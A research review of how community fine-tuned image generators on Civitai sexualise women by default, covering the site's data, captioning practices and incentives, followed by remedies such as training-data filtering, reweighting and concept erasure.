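Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 40.6 million images that users posted on Civitai between November 2022 and December 2024, along with 231,252 models, nearly all of them adapters. Researchers chose the prompts in most of the experiments covered so far, but Civitai's users write their own, so their images reflect both what people asked for and how the models responded.

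### What users post

Civitai rates every image on a five-step scale from PG to XXX. Wagner and Cetinic count everything above PG as NSFW. The next level, PG-13, includes revealing clothes but also violence and light gore, so an image they count as NSFW could show a woman in a bikini or a bloody sword fight.

By this measure, the NSFW share of new images rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. It stayed near half from February to September 2023, climbed to 80% by June 2024 and then levelled off. The site grew from about 27,000 images a month to 5.5 million over the two years, so the 41% figure reflects a small community of early users.

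In December 2023, Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, argued that less than 20% of the site's content was "PG-13 or above", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Wagner and Cetinic's count was 56% at the time. Maier may have been counting something other than newly posted images.

Wagner and Cetinic used a program to estimate the gender and age of the people in a sample of 40,636 images. It detected 29,073 people, with 6.24 women for every man. The estimated average age was 23.7 for women and 31.2 for men. Of the images of women, 85.4% were rated above PG, compared with 73.7% of the images of men.

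Those two percentages seem to describe late 2024 better than the whole period. Pooling the paper's monthly figures gives roughly 82% for women and 68% for men, a similar gap. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since Civitai's ratings come partly from NSFW classifiers, which wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men.

In the monthly figures, the NSFW share rose for men as well as women between January and December 2024, from 48% to 75% for pictures of men and from 69% to 86% for pictures of women. The ratio of women to men stayed between five and seven, so the growth in NSFW content didn't come from women displacing men.

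The difference is much larger in the tags that creators use to advertise their models, and measuring it doesn't require an image classifier. Creators added "sexy" to 21% of the models tagged "woman" and to 1.3% of those tagged "man". About half of the 30 most downloaded adapters are general tools, such as those for adding detail or avoiding badly drawn hands, but at least six are made to produce images of nudity or sex.

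### Ten checkpoints, one seed

All of this describes what people make and advertise. Wagner and Cetinic tested for sexualised defaults only once, on a small scale. They gave the single-word prompts "woman" and "man" to the ten most downloaded checkpoints and to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, from which nearly all of the ten derive. They used the same settings and seed for every model.

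Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The two base models also depicted women and men differently, but less starkly.

This is the most direct evidence that popular checkpoints sexualise women more than their base models do, but it consists of only 24 images. The comparison with the base models is especially weak because it relies on one picture of a woman from each of the two. Even if 40% of each base model's pictures of women showed them undressed, there would be a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both women in the sample were clothed, which would wrongly suggest that the base models don't sexualise women.

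The ten checkpoints together are more informative. If each showed women nude in only 20% of its pictures, and the results were independent, more than half of the ten results would be nudes less than 1% of the time. The results aren't independent, though, because related models that start from identical noise tend to produce related pictures, so one unlucky seed could affect most of the set. Generating about 400 images per model and prompt would estimate each model's share of nudes to within about five percentage points, but nobody seems to have published such a test for these checkpoints.

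The prompt also matters, and the same checkpoints may produce much less sexualised images when given "a woman repairing a bicycle". The finding is believable and fits what the creators say they are making, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Who writes the captions

Fine-tuning normally requires a caption for each picture. Writing captions by hand takes a long time for large datasets, according to the documentation for sd-scripts, a collection of training scripts that includes programs for captioning images automatically. The main program labels images with tags in the style of Danbooru, an image board for anime art, and others write ordinary sentences.

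Danbooru's users describe each picture with tags from a shared vocabulary. Wagner and Cetinic sorted 35,559 of these tags into categories. Many are sexually explicit, and comparatively few deal with subjects such as nature or art history. A tagger is a model trained to predict these tags from a picture. For each training image, it produces a list such as "red dress, white background", which the training software uses as the caption. People who use the resulting adapter type the same words as prompts.

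Training software often saves the captions inside the finished file, so Wagner and Cetinic looked for them in the 40,000 most downloaded models. They compared the captions with each labelling program's typical vocabulary, treated files with fewer than five matches as unknown, and identified the program for about 11,000 models. Over 70% of these used Danbooru's vocabulary. Another 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, which writes full sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its word list.

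Danbooru tags also appeared outside anime, in 42.6% of the models made to imitate real people. About half of all models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised minors.

The 11,000 files aren't a random sample, because they come only from creators whose software kept the captions, and those programs may also be the ones that come with a Danbooru tagger. The "half" also includes any model with a single sexual tag, even if that tag described only a few of the training pictures. Still, Danbooru's vocabulary is so much more common than the alternative in this sample that it is very probably the usual one among popular adapters.

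### How a neutral word picks up a sexual meaning

An accurate sexual tag can confine sexual content to prompts that use it, so training with such tags does not necessarily make a model's default output sexual.

Suppose someone trains an adapter on 100 pictures of adult women, all tagged "solo", meaning that one person is in the picture. In 60 of them the woman is half-dressed. The tagger adds a tag for this to 40 of those pictures but omits it from the other 20. A user later types only "solo".

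The result depends on how the network has learned to treat a missing tag. If it associates a missing tag with ordinary clothes, its output reflects only the 60 untagged pictures, 20 of which show half-dressed women, so the share is 33%. If a missing tag leaves clothing unspecified, the output reflects all 100 pictures and the share is 60%. A real adapter would fall somewhere in between, and the base model's existing biases would also shift the result.

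With a perfect tagger, those two figures would be 0% and 60%. If the creator deleted all the sexual tags but kept the pictures, both would be 60%. **Deleting the tags alone could therefore make the default worse**, because the network would then associate undress only with neutral words.

Several things push real adapters towards the higher figure. Training on an image of a half-dressed woman adjusts the network's response to the whole caption, including "solo", not just to the tag for undress. Some details have no tag. Training software can also drop tags or entire captions at random, which is supposed to make the adapter more flexible but also trains it to produce undress when the caption doesn't mention it.

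Wagner and Cetinic reproduce the tags of one adapter trained on 108 pictures of a character. "Bare shoulders" applies to 84 of the pictures and "kimono" to 49. These add up to 133, which is 25 more than the number of pictures, so at least 25 of the 49 kimono pictures must also have bare shoulders. Someone who uses this adapter and asks for a kimono may well get bare shoulders too.

Nobody appears to have trained the same adapter twice, once with Danbooru tags and once with plain sentences, and compared the results on neutral prompts. The evidence so far shows that the labels are common and that many of the training pictures behind popular adapters are sexual, but not how much the choice of tagger adds to the effect of the pictures.

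### Tags, attention and rewards

Creators choose promotional tags for a finished model so people will find it. Civitai doesn't disclose how these tags affect a model's visibility, but Wagner and Cetinic think popular ones probably help. Even adapters that only change the drawing style are often tagged "female". If creators copy the tags of successful models, and visitors then see more models with those tags, the pattern reinforces itself.

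Civitai users can also tip creators in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, and vote for models to appear in its online generator. Wagner and Cetinic argue that this system rewards whatever attracts the most engagement, and cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues in which NSFW images received more likes and comments than other images.

Ghosh and colleagues examined a more direct incentive, the "bounties" that Civitai users post as paid requests for an image or a model. The team collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They classed a request as NSFW if Civitai had rated any of its example images R or higher, or if the text asked for explicit content. This definition is stricter than Wagner and Cetinic's, which also counts PG-13 images.

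By this definition, 48% of the requests were NSFW, and by September 2024 they made up more than half of each week's total. They paid only slightly more than other requests, averaging $6.00 compared with $5.30. Creators who wanted to earn Buzz therefore had little reason to prefer NSFW requests, except that there were so many.

About 62% of the requests were for a LoRA adapter. Once one person has paid a few dollars for an adapter that makes a particular kind of picture, anyone who obtains the file can make similar pictures or merge the adapter into a checkpoint.

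There is decent evidence for each part of the loop, but not for the loop as a whole. To show that rewards cause the sexualisation, someone would have to change the rewards and see whether creators made something else. The levelling-off after June 2024 doesn't settle the question, because even a self-reinforcing process has to slow down once four in five images are NSFW.

### Demand or default

A sceptic could accept all of these numbers but deny that they show the models are biased. Civitai may be full of sexual images of women because its users want them and can't make them elsewhere. Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) raise this possibility in *Civiverse*, an earlier study of the site's prompts. They found a strong and growing preference for explicit content, but caution that the site's technically skilled users may skew the results, and note that services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly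 have strict rules against NSFW content.

The objection is a strong one, because the share of NSFW images can't reveal a default by itself. Write the share as

S = q·a + (1 − q)·d

where q is the share of images whose prompts asked for NSFW content, a is how often those prompts produced it, and d is how often the other prompts produced it anyway. Only d measures the default. Suppose a is 1. Then S is 80% if q is 80% and d is zero, so that the models do exactly what people ask. But S is also 80% if q is 50% and d is 60%, which would be a severe default. The researchers have many of the prompts, so someone could estimate d, but Wagner and Cetinic leave a closer look at prompting to future work.

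Moriarty analysed 7.4 million Midjourney prompts in *How AI-generated images are reinforcing gender stereotypes* and found that users requested women twice as often as men. The prompts for women were mostly about their looks, while those for men were more about what they were doing. Midjourney forbids nudity, so people evidently ask for women more often even where they can't get pornography.

Civitai's ratio of about six to one is still much higher than two to one. Self-selection could explain the gap, and so could models that draw a woman when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. The ratios also measure different things, since one is based on prompts and the other on posted pictures.

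The bounties also support the demand explanation, because they are direct requests with money attached and almost half were NSFW. The most active fifth of requesters posted 49% of the NSFW requests and 53% of the others, so the NSFW requests did not come from just a handful of enthusiasts.

Demand probably explains most of the 80%, so the figure shouldn't count as a measure of bias in the models. But over time, demand also shapes the defaults. People who want sexual pictures of women train checkpoints that make them well, downloads push those checkpoints up the rankings, and the next person looking for a good general-purpose model finds them there. If the checkpoint test is even roughly right, that person types "woman" and gets a nude without asking for one.

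This would also explain how community models can draw an ordinary woman differently from their base models without anyone intending it. The base model already has a mild tendency, and fine-tuning strengthens it because the model's creators chose the training pictures for another purpose.

### Bans, payment pressure and a divided site

Civitai has changed its rules considerably since Wagner and Cetinic's data ended. The site first prohibited bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, although Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests afterwards. The next changes came under financial pressure. In May 2025 the site lost its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users would be unable to buy Buzz by card from 23 May.

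In the same month Civitai banned all models made to imitate real people. It cited payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Wagner and Cetinic had counted 33,804 such adapters, about 15% of the total. Among the bounties for real people, 289 of the 323 targets were women.

The models removed from Civitai stayed in circulation. Users had archived many of them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found thousands on another host by July. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that 63% of the sexual models in one public archive had been taken down from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

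The ban is worth having because it protects identifiable people, but it has little to do with defaults. An adapter for one actress doesn't change how a general checkpoint draws an unnamed woman.

Other changes that year concerned sexual content in general:

- In July, Civitai stopped allowing new images rated R or higher from Stability AI's newer models, because the company's terms had changed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL were exempt, so the bases of most popular checkpoints carried on as before.
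- Also in July, the site restricted access from the United Kingdom, as Wagner and Cetinic note.
- In October, Civitai (2025) announced that users could no longer spend Blue Buzz, the kind it pays out as rewards, on NSFW images. They need another kind, called Yellow Buzz, for those.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a competing site, also temporarily restricted pornographic models, again because of payment processors.

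In April 2026 Civitai split into two sites. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* describes civitai.com as the safe-for-work version and says civitai.red now hosts all mature content. No count comparable to Wagner and Cetinic's seems to exist for either site, so it isn't clear whether creators now make fewer sexual models or just list them on a different site.

Automatic labelling is still standard. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's change log, describes a built-in trainer that can run a tagger or a caption writer over every image in a dataset. Since November 2026 the trainer has left out "junk and source tags" by default, such as those for low resolution or official artwork. Creators can edit the list of excluded tags. They can also filter the training images by tag, which is more promising if the earlier argument about labels is right. Rewards also still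 depend on engagement. In August the site began paying creators Blue Buzz when other users put stickers on their content.

The split affects what visitors see more than what they download. According to the same notes, a model can have a different title, description and cover image on civitai.com and civitai.red. Civitai checks the safe-for-work listing for mature content, but both listings share the same files. A cautious visitor can therefore choose a checkpoint with a cover image of a fully clothed person and download the same weights as someone on the other site.

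## Filtering explicit images out of the training data

Most of the popular checkpoints on Civitai derive from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Stable Diffusion XL. Hobbyists largely skipped Stable Diffusion 2, the version in between, partly because its developers had removed explicit images from the training data. Filtering is the earliest remedy for sexualised output because it happens before the model is trained. Its effects should carry over to the checkpoints and adapters that people build on the base model.

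An NSFW classifier scores every image, usually between 0 and 1. The developer drops every image that scores above a chosen threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Applying this to an existing model means retraining it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeRedir* that retraining on selected data takes a lot of computing power and often makes harmless pictures worse. Developers therefore prefer to filter before the main training run, and any mistake in the filter then takes a lot of computing power to undo.

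### What a stricter threshold costs

A lower threshold catches more explicit images but also discards more harmless ones. Let π be the share of explicit images in the data, r the fraction of those that the filter catches, and f the fraction of harmless images that it flags by mistake. After filtering, explicit images make up this share of the data:

π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The table applies the formula to two made-up filters and a dataset of 100 million images. It assumes that 3% of the images are explicit, the share that LAION's classifier flagged in LAION-5B.

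| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit images caught (r) | 80% | 98% |
| Harmless images flagged (f) | 1% | 10% |
| Explicit images left | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Harmless images lost | 970,000 | 9.7 million |
| Explicit share after filtering | 0.62% | 0.07% |

The strict filter leaves a tenth as many explicit images, but more than three-quarters of what it discards is harmless. Classifiers tend to confuse nudes with similar pictures, such as those of swimmers or dancers, so the harmless images lost to a strict threshold probably include disproportionately many ordinary pictures of bodies.

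OpenAI explained in 2022 how it had made this choice for DALL·E 2. It built one classifier for violent images and one for sexual images. It started each with a definition and a few hundred examples and counterexamples, then improved it in rounds. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To reduce misses, the team found examples that the classifier got wrong, searched the unlabelled data for similar images and had people label those too.

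OpenAI then set strict thresholds because it reasoned that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it more later. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images broke none of the company's rules.

### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The developers filtered the training data using LAION's NSFW detector with a "p_unsafe" threshold of 0.1, according to the model card in Microsoft's catalogue and a related one on Hugging Face. Both cards call this setting conservative. If the score were an accurate probability, the filter would discard an image with an 85% chance of being harmless.

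Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told users on Discord that the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornographic ones. Image generators can combine things they learned from separate pictures, so a model trained on both pictures of children and pornography might produce sexual images of children even if its training data contained none.

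Many users were angry. The Decoder quoted a Discord moderator who argued that nobody restricts what artists can draw with a brush, so nobody should restrict the new tools. Mostaque replied that no critic could explain why publishing a model trained on both kinds of image would make sense.

Users also complained because version 2 was worse at depicting celebrities and no longer imitated named artists. Losing the ability to imitate artists angered people most, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. Fortune reported that Mostaque attributed the drop in NSFW images to filtering, but the other changes to the way the new version encodes text. Version 2 had replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP.

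Two weeks later Stability AI loosened the filter. According to *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives. The company made version 2.1 by fine-tuning version 2.0 on data filtered this way, and reported better anatomy and hands. This suggests that the original filter had discarded useful pictures of people, although the extra training may have helped by itself.

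Stable Diffusion XL followed in July 2023. Its technical report contains no details about explicit images in the training data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes from how people use the model that Stability AI appears to have resumed training on explicit images.

### How much of the drop the filter explains

Kamachee and colleagues used three words associated with nudity to search Civitai for images made with each generation of Stable Diffusion. They also counted the fine-tuned models tagged NSFW.

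| | Version 1 | Version 2 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for explicit images | over 179,000 | 128 | over 300,000 |
| Fine-tuned models tagged NSFW | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| NSFW models for each safe one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The search counts are rough. Each combines the results of three searches, so an image that matches two of the words counts twice. Civitai also stops counting at 100,000 results per search, so the true totals for version 1 and probably XL are higher.

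A bigger problem is that few people used version 2 for anything. Dividing the number of NSFW models by the ratio in the last row gives about 76,000 safe models for version 1 and 930 for version 2. People made about 80 times as many safe models for version 1 as for version 2, and about 200 times as many NSFW models. Most of the gap in NSFW models therefore reflects version 2's general unpopularity, but a factor of about 2.5 is specific to NSFW content.

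Kamachee and colleagues don't give a count of safe images, so the same correction isn't possible for the search hits. If the number of images were proportional to the number of safe models, the 1,400-fold gap between versions 1 and 2 would shrink to about 17-fold. That is still a large gap, but the estimate depends on an untested assumption.

Adjusting for popularity may also overcorrect, because the filter was one reason version 2 was unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that the community had abandoned it because it couldn't generate NSFW content. Others presumably left because of changes in how it handled artists and celebrities, which Mostaque said had nothing to do with the filter. The new text encoder may also have responded differently to requests for nudity, regardless of what the training images showed.

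Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed. The filter very probably reduced explicit use of version 2, but the search counts make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or violent content when asked for it. Popularity and text encoders can't explain the result, because the two models differed only in their data. OpenAI didn't publish any figures.

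A developer's statement that it filtered the data isn't very informative without details of the filter. For example, Kamachee and colleagues note that Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered the training data for an open-weight video model by NSFW score, yet people use that model heavily for explicit videos. The team also checked disclosures by the developers of ten popular open-weight video models. Only Alibaba mentioned filtering explicit images in its technical report. A second developer confirmed by email that it had used a filter but didn't specify the procedure, and the team found no information about the other eight.

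### What remains after filtering

Version 2 could still produce sexual images. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions inappropriate images from version 2.1 as evidence that filtering alone is insufficient. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which version 2 models generated sexually explicit content.

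Sexualised defaults survived as well, both in version 2.0, which Schramowski and colleagues tested, and in version 2.1, which Ghosh and Caliskan used.

There are several possible reasons. The detector must have missed some explicit images, and even a 2% miss rate would leave many in a dataset of billions. Version 2.1 also used the looser setting. And an NSFW filter is supposed to keep pictures of clothed people, including many that are mildly sexualised.

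Removing explicit pictures increases the share of those milder pictures in the remaining data. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of women, of which 100 are explicit, 300 show a clothed woman posing and 600 show a woman busy with something. A perfect filter would remove the 100 explicit pictures, leaving 900, and the share showing a clothed woman posing would rise from 30% to 33%. A model that follows the proportions in its data would stop producing unrequested nudity but would show clothed women posing slightly more often.

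A real filter would probably also remove some of the posed pictures, especially those with swimwear or underwear, so their share could fall. But no nudity threshold will remove pictures like the one of the smiling vet in the POSE audit.

### Fewer pictures of women

OpenAI noticed a side effect of filtering when it compared its two GLIDE models. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

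OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging pictures of women more readily than similar pictures of men. To check whether the filters were removing more images of women, the team counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%.

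If the data originally had 1,000 captions with each word, filtering would leave 860 for "woman" and 940 for "man". A developer can correct this by giving the remaining pictures more weight in training:

1,000 / 860 ≈ 1.16 for "woman"

1,000 / 940 ≈ 1.06 for "man"

On average, multiplying a picture's training loss by 1.16 has the same effect as including it 1.16 times in the training data. The 860 pictures then count as much as the original 1,000, and so do the 940.

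Without the correction, women's share in this example falls from 50% to 47.8%, far too little to explain why the CEOs became almost exclusively male. The filters may have removed a larger share of the pictures relevant to that prompt, and guidance could have exaggerated the difference. OpenAI also didn't report how many pictures it looked at, so the number may have been small.

OpenAI's actual method didn't use words at all. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers of examples from each, and gave each image x in the filtered data the weight

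w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

For example, if the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains after filtering counts as four.

The classifier must not be too accurate, or the weights won't correct the balance between women and men. Suppose it could predict exactly which images the filters remove, and the filters keep 95% of the data. Every surviving image is more common in the filtered dataset by the same factor of 1 / 0.95, so they would all get a weight of 0.95 and the balance wouldn't change. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier, a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model. It could recognise broad kinds of picture that the filters had thinned out, but couldn't reliably tell which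 individual images they would remove.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights, and its output for the previously biased prompts became much more like the unfiltered model's.

Reweighting only undoes the bias that filtering adds. The unfiltered model already drew more male than female CEOs, and even a perfect correction would restore that imbalance. For sexualised defaults, though, filtering and reweighting complement each other well, because the filter removes explicit pictures of women and reweighting gives their share of the training to the remaining pictures of women. OpenAI counted caption words and didn't measure how women looked in the generated images, so it isn't known how well this works in practice.

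### A model trained only on "safe" images

Freepik trained an image generator called F-Lite on about 80 million images, all marked safe for work. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of beauty standards, reported that 22% of the generated images contained explicit content despite the safe training data. That figure combines results from F-Lite and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so it isn't a rate for F-Lite alone.

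It also measures more than explicit content. The team asked 60 women and non-binary people in the UK to rate 1,200 images, with three ratings for each. One question was whether an image contained nudity or was sexualised, on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). About 56% of the ratings were 1, 22% were 2 or 3, and 22% were 4 or higher. A picture of a woman in tight clothes could be rated 4 or higher without showing any nudity.

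Dinkar and colleagues don't give F-Lite's share separately, but they found no significant difference between the two models' ratings (p = 0.76). The average ratings were only about 0.02 points apart, calculated from the published statistics. F-Lite's share is therefore probably close to 22% as well, although models with equal averages can have different shares of high ratings. The published examples include nudity from both models.

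Surprisingly, a model trained only on images labelled safe did no better than Stable Diffusion 3.5. Many of the labels may have been wrong. Dinkar and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company knows how accurate the labels are. Or the labels may have been correct but counted swimwear and underwear as safe, and the model extrapolated from those images.

The prompts may also have contributed. They were for full-length photos and mostly described physical traits, including "voluptuous" and "flabby" as well as harmless ones such as blue eyes. Half of the images came from longer descriptions written by language models, which may have added more physical detail. An ordinary prompt for a woman on a park bench could well produce fewer sexualised pictures.

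Most importantly, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite have different designs and different training data, so some other difference could hide a benefit from F-Lite's filter. The study is good evidence that a "safe" label on the training data doesn't guarantee safe output, but it can't show how much worse F-Lite would have been without the filter.

### Removing pictures of children

Mostaque chose to remove pornography and keep the pictures of children. Child-safety organisations also recommend the opposite, removing pictures of children, when a dataset contains adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested how well this works by training matched pairs of models, as OpenAI had done, and published the results.

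They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. In a test set of about 10,000 images, the best method found 93.9% of those with children, but it also flagged 35% of those without. A method that used only the picture found fewer, 87.9%, but wrongly flagged only 10.9%. Even the best method would miss millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions.

The team then used two datasets, one with 2.3 million general images and one with 34 million images that contained faces. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another after filtering out about 27% of them. Everything else was the same, including the order of the training data. They generated 50 images for each of the prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground", and asked people to rate them.

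The filtered models could draw women as easily as before, but on both datasets mothers looked older. Pictures of mothers often include their children, so the filter removes many of these pictures. The mothers who remain are probably older on average, because those with grown-up children are less likely to have a child in the picture. On the face dataset, "woman" and "mother" also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures and fewer photographs.

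Creţu and colleagues suspected that false alarms might be responsible, so they repeated the experiment with filters that raised fewer. On the face dataset, mothers no longer looked significantly older, and images of "woman" were no longer significantly more stylised. On the general dataset, however, mothers became more stylised and playgrounds became harder to generate. The researchers expect a larger dataset to help the model stay able to draw these subjects, but not to prevent changes in how the subjects look. If a filter removes one kind of mother more often than another, their proportions in the training data change, however many pictures remain.

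The same reasoning applies to NSFW filters. A filter that removes young women more often than older women should raise the average age of the women who remain in the data, and one that removes women at the beach should leave a larger share indoors. Some of these shifts might be welcome, because image generators tend to make women look younger than men. But they are accidental, and a developer who checks only how much nudity remains won't notice them.

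### Whether an imperfect filter is worth having

Anyone with a model's weights can restore a filtered concept by fine-tuning, even if the filter was perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering does not protect open-weight models from people determined to misuse them. Kamachee and colleagues disagree with some people's inference from such findings that filtering these models is pointless.

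Kamachee and colleagues argue that extra cost and effort reduce harm even when they don't prevent it. Someone who wants explicit images from a filtered model first has to collect pictures and train the model on them, or find a version someone else has trained. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and some of them will give up. The paper compares this to online piracy, where research found that removing pirated content from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined users could still find it.

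The comparison has a weakness. Critics of Stable Diffusion 2 didn't have to fine-tune anything, because version 1 was still available and worked well. When one developer filters its data and others don't, much of the effect may be that people switch models. Kamachee and colleagues respond that large developers' early choices shape what users expect and what other developers build, so precautions by several companies add up. This is plausible, but Stability AI's apparent return to unfiltered data with XL suggests that users' expectations can also push developers away from filtering.

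The case for filtering is stronger for sexualised defaults than for deliberate misuse. Filtering would hardly slow down a determined user, who can fine-tune nudity back into the model, but someone who types "a woman on a park bench" and doesn't want nudity has no reason to do that. Filtering can protect them unless they download a checkpoint that someone else has fine-tuned on explicit images, which they could easily do unknowingly on a site like Civitai.

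## Editing a trained model so that it stops producing nudity

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of a model's development. Concept erasure instead changes the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity. This takes little time by comparison. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, timed six methods, and five of them took between half a minute and a little over two hours.

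The edit is part of the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it, whereas a separate safety checker is easier to leave out. But further training may undo the edit.

### Training the model away from a word

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, needs only a word for the concept and no collection of pictures. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student. In the notation used earlier, the loss that Kim and colleagues give for it is

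E‖ε_θ(c) − {ε*(∅) − η[ε*(c) − ε*(∅)]}‖²

- c is the word to erase, here "nudity", and ∅ is the empty prompt.
- ε_θ(c) is the student's noise estimate when the prompt is "nudity". Training changes only this.
- ε*(∅) is the teacher's estimate with no prompt at all.
- ε*(c) − ε*(∅) is the difference that the word "nudity" makes to the teacher's estimate.
- The minus sign in front of η reverses that difference, and η sets how far the student has to go in the opposite direction.

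The part in curly brackets is the guidance formula with λ = −η. A sampler could use this formula to steer a single picture away from nudity, but ESD trains the student to steer away without it whenever the word appears in the prompt.

The rough formula for guidance implies that the student also learns to avoid showing people. If 30% of all pictures show a person, compared with 95% of pictures captioned "nudity", then with η = 1 the formula leaves people in only about 1% of the pictures for that prompt. This happens because the loss pushes the student away from everything that sets nudity apart, including the presence of a person. This hardly matters for the prompt "nudity", but the same weights are used for the prompt "a person", so the edit could affect those pictures too.

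ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image, and ESD-u trains the other layers. *SafeDiffusion-R1* lists 646 NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 312 for ESD-x and 121 for ESD-u. The smaller reduction from ESD-x makes sense, because most I2P prompts are innocuously worded, and changing how the model responds to "nudity" does little for a prompt that never mentions it.

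### Changing what a word contributes

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no training. In cross-attention, the network computes a key and a value (the content passed on to the image) for each piece of the prompt. It computes each by multiplying the text vector by a matrix W, which UCE replaces with a new matrix W′.

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give the objective behind UCE and a related method, MACE. Let e be the text vector of a concept to erase, a the vector of a harmless replacement, and p the vector of a concept to preserve. The new matrix should minimise

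Σ‖W′e − Wa‖² + Σ‖W′p − Wp‖²

The first sum asks that "nudity" should now produce whatever the replacement used to produce. The second asks that every preserved word should produce what it did before. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives the exact solution:

W′ = (Σ W a eᵀ + Σ W p pᵀ)(Σ e eᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket combines each word's vector with the output it should have, and the inverse corrects for overlap between the words' vectors. The inverse exists only if those vectors span the whole space, so the developer needs either a long list of preserved words or to add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting.

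If S is the matrix in the second bracket and there is only one concept to erase, the solution can be rearranged to show what happens to any other word x:

W′x = Wx + (eᵀS⁻¹x) W(a − e)

The edit shifts every word in the same direction, from "nudity" towards the replacement, by an amount that depends on how much the word overlaps with "nudity". A word with no overlap does not shift. "Swimmer" might get 40% of the full shift, although nobody asked for it to change. Adding "swimmer" to the preserved list brings its shift closer to zero.

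MACE, designed to erase many concepts at once, combines this kind of edit with LoRA adapters. *SafeDiffusion-R1* lists 182 detections for UCE and 109 for MACE.

Pham and colleagues point out that editing attention directly, as UCE does, can make an erased word produce nonsense. UCE's objective doesn't limit how strange the output can become, whereas ESD's does, because its student model is trained to match noise estimates that belong to realistic pictures.

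### What came after ESD and UCE

ESD and UCE both identify the concept by a word, but a model can draw something without being given its usual name. Pham and colleagues tested this with objects by adding random noise to the text vector for "a photo of Church". At a noise ratio of 0.3, "church" was still among an image classifier's top five guesses for 91% of the pictures. Suppressing one vector therefore leaves many nearby vectors that can still produce the concept.

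Their remedy is to train on the word "nudity" in varied contexts, such as "nudity portrait" and "nudity man", and to pair each phrase with a copy that has a neutral word in its place, so that the model learns from the shared context what to leave unchanged. This cut ESD's I2P detections from 377 to 212 and UCE's from 253 to 196. It didn't help ACE, a newer method, whose detections rose from 39 to 49.

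Other successors train the model to withstand attempts to bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn searches for prompts that still produce nudity and trains the text encoder to resist them, which took almost 22 hours in Kim and colleagues' comparison. STEREO does something similar with learned text vectors. SAeUron instead works on the network's internal activity while it generates a picture. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into more interpretable features, then suppresses those linked to the concept.

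*SafeDiffusion-R1* lists 23 nudity detections for AdvUnlearn and 18 for SAeUron. For two other methods it lists 838 and 906, both more than it lists for the unedited model.

### Rewarding safe pictures

Preference training methods such as Safe-DPO use pairs of pictures for the same harmful prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and make the model more likely to produce the safe one. Safe-DPO's pairs are fixed in advance, so its training can't adapt to new problems that appear as the model changes.

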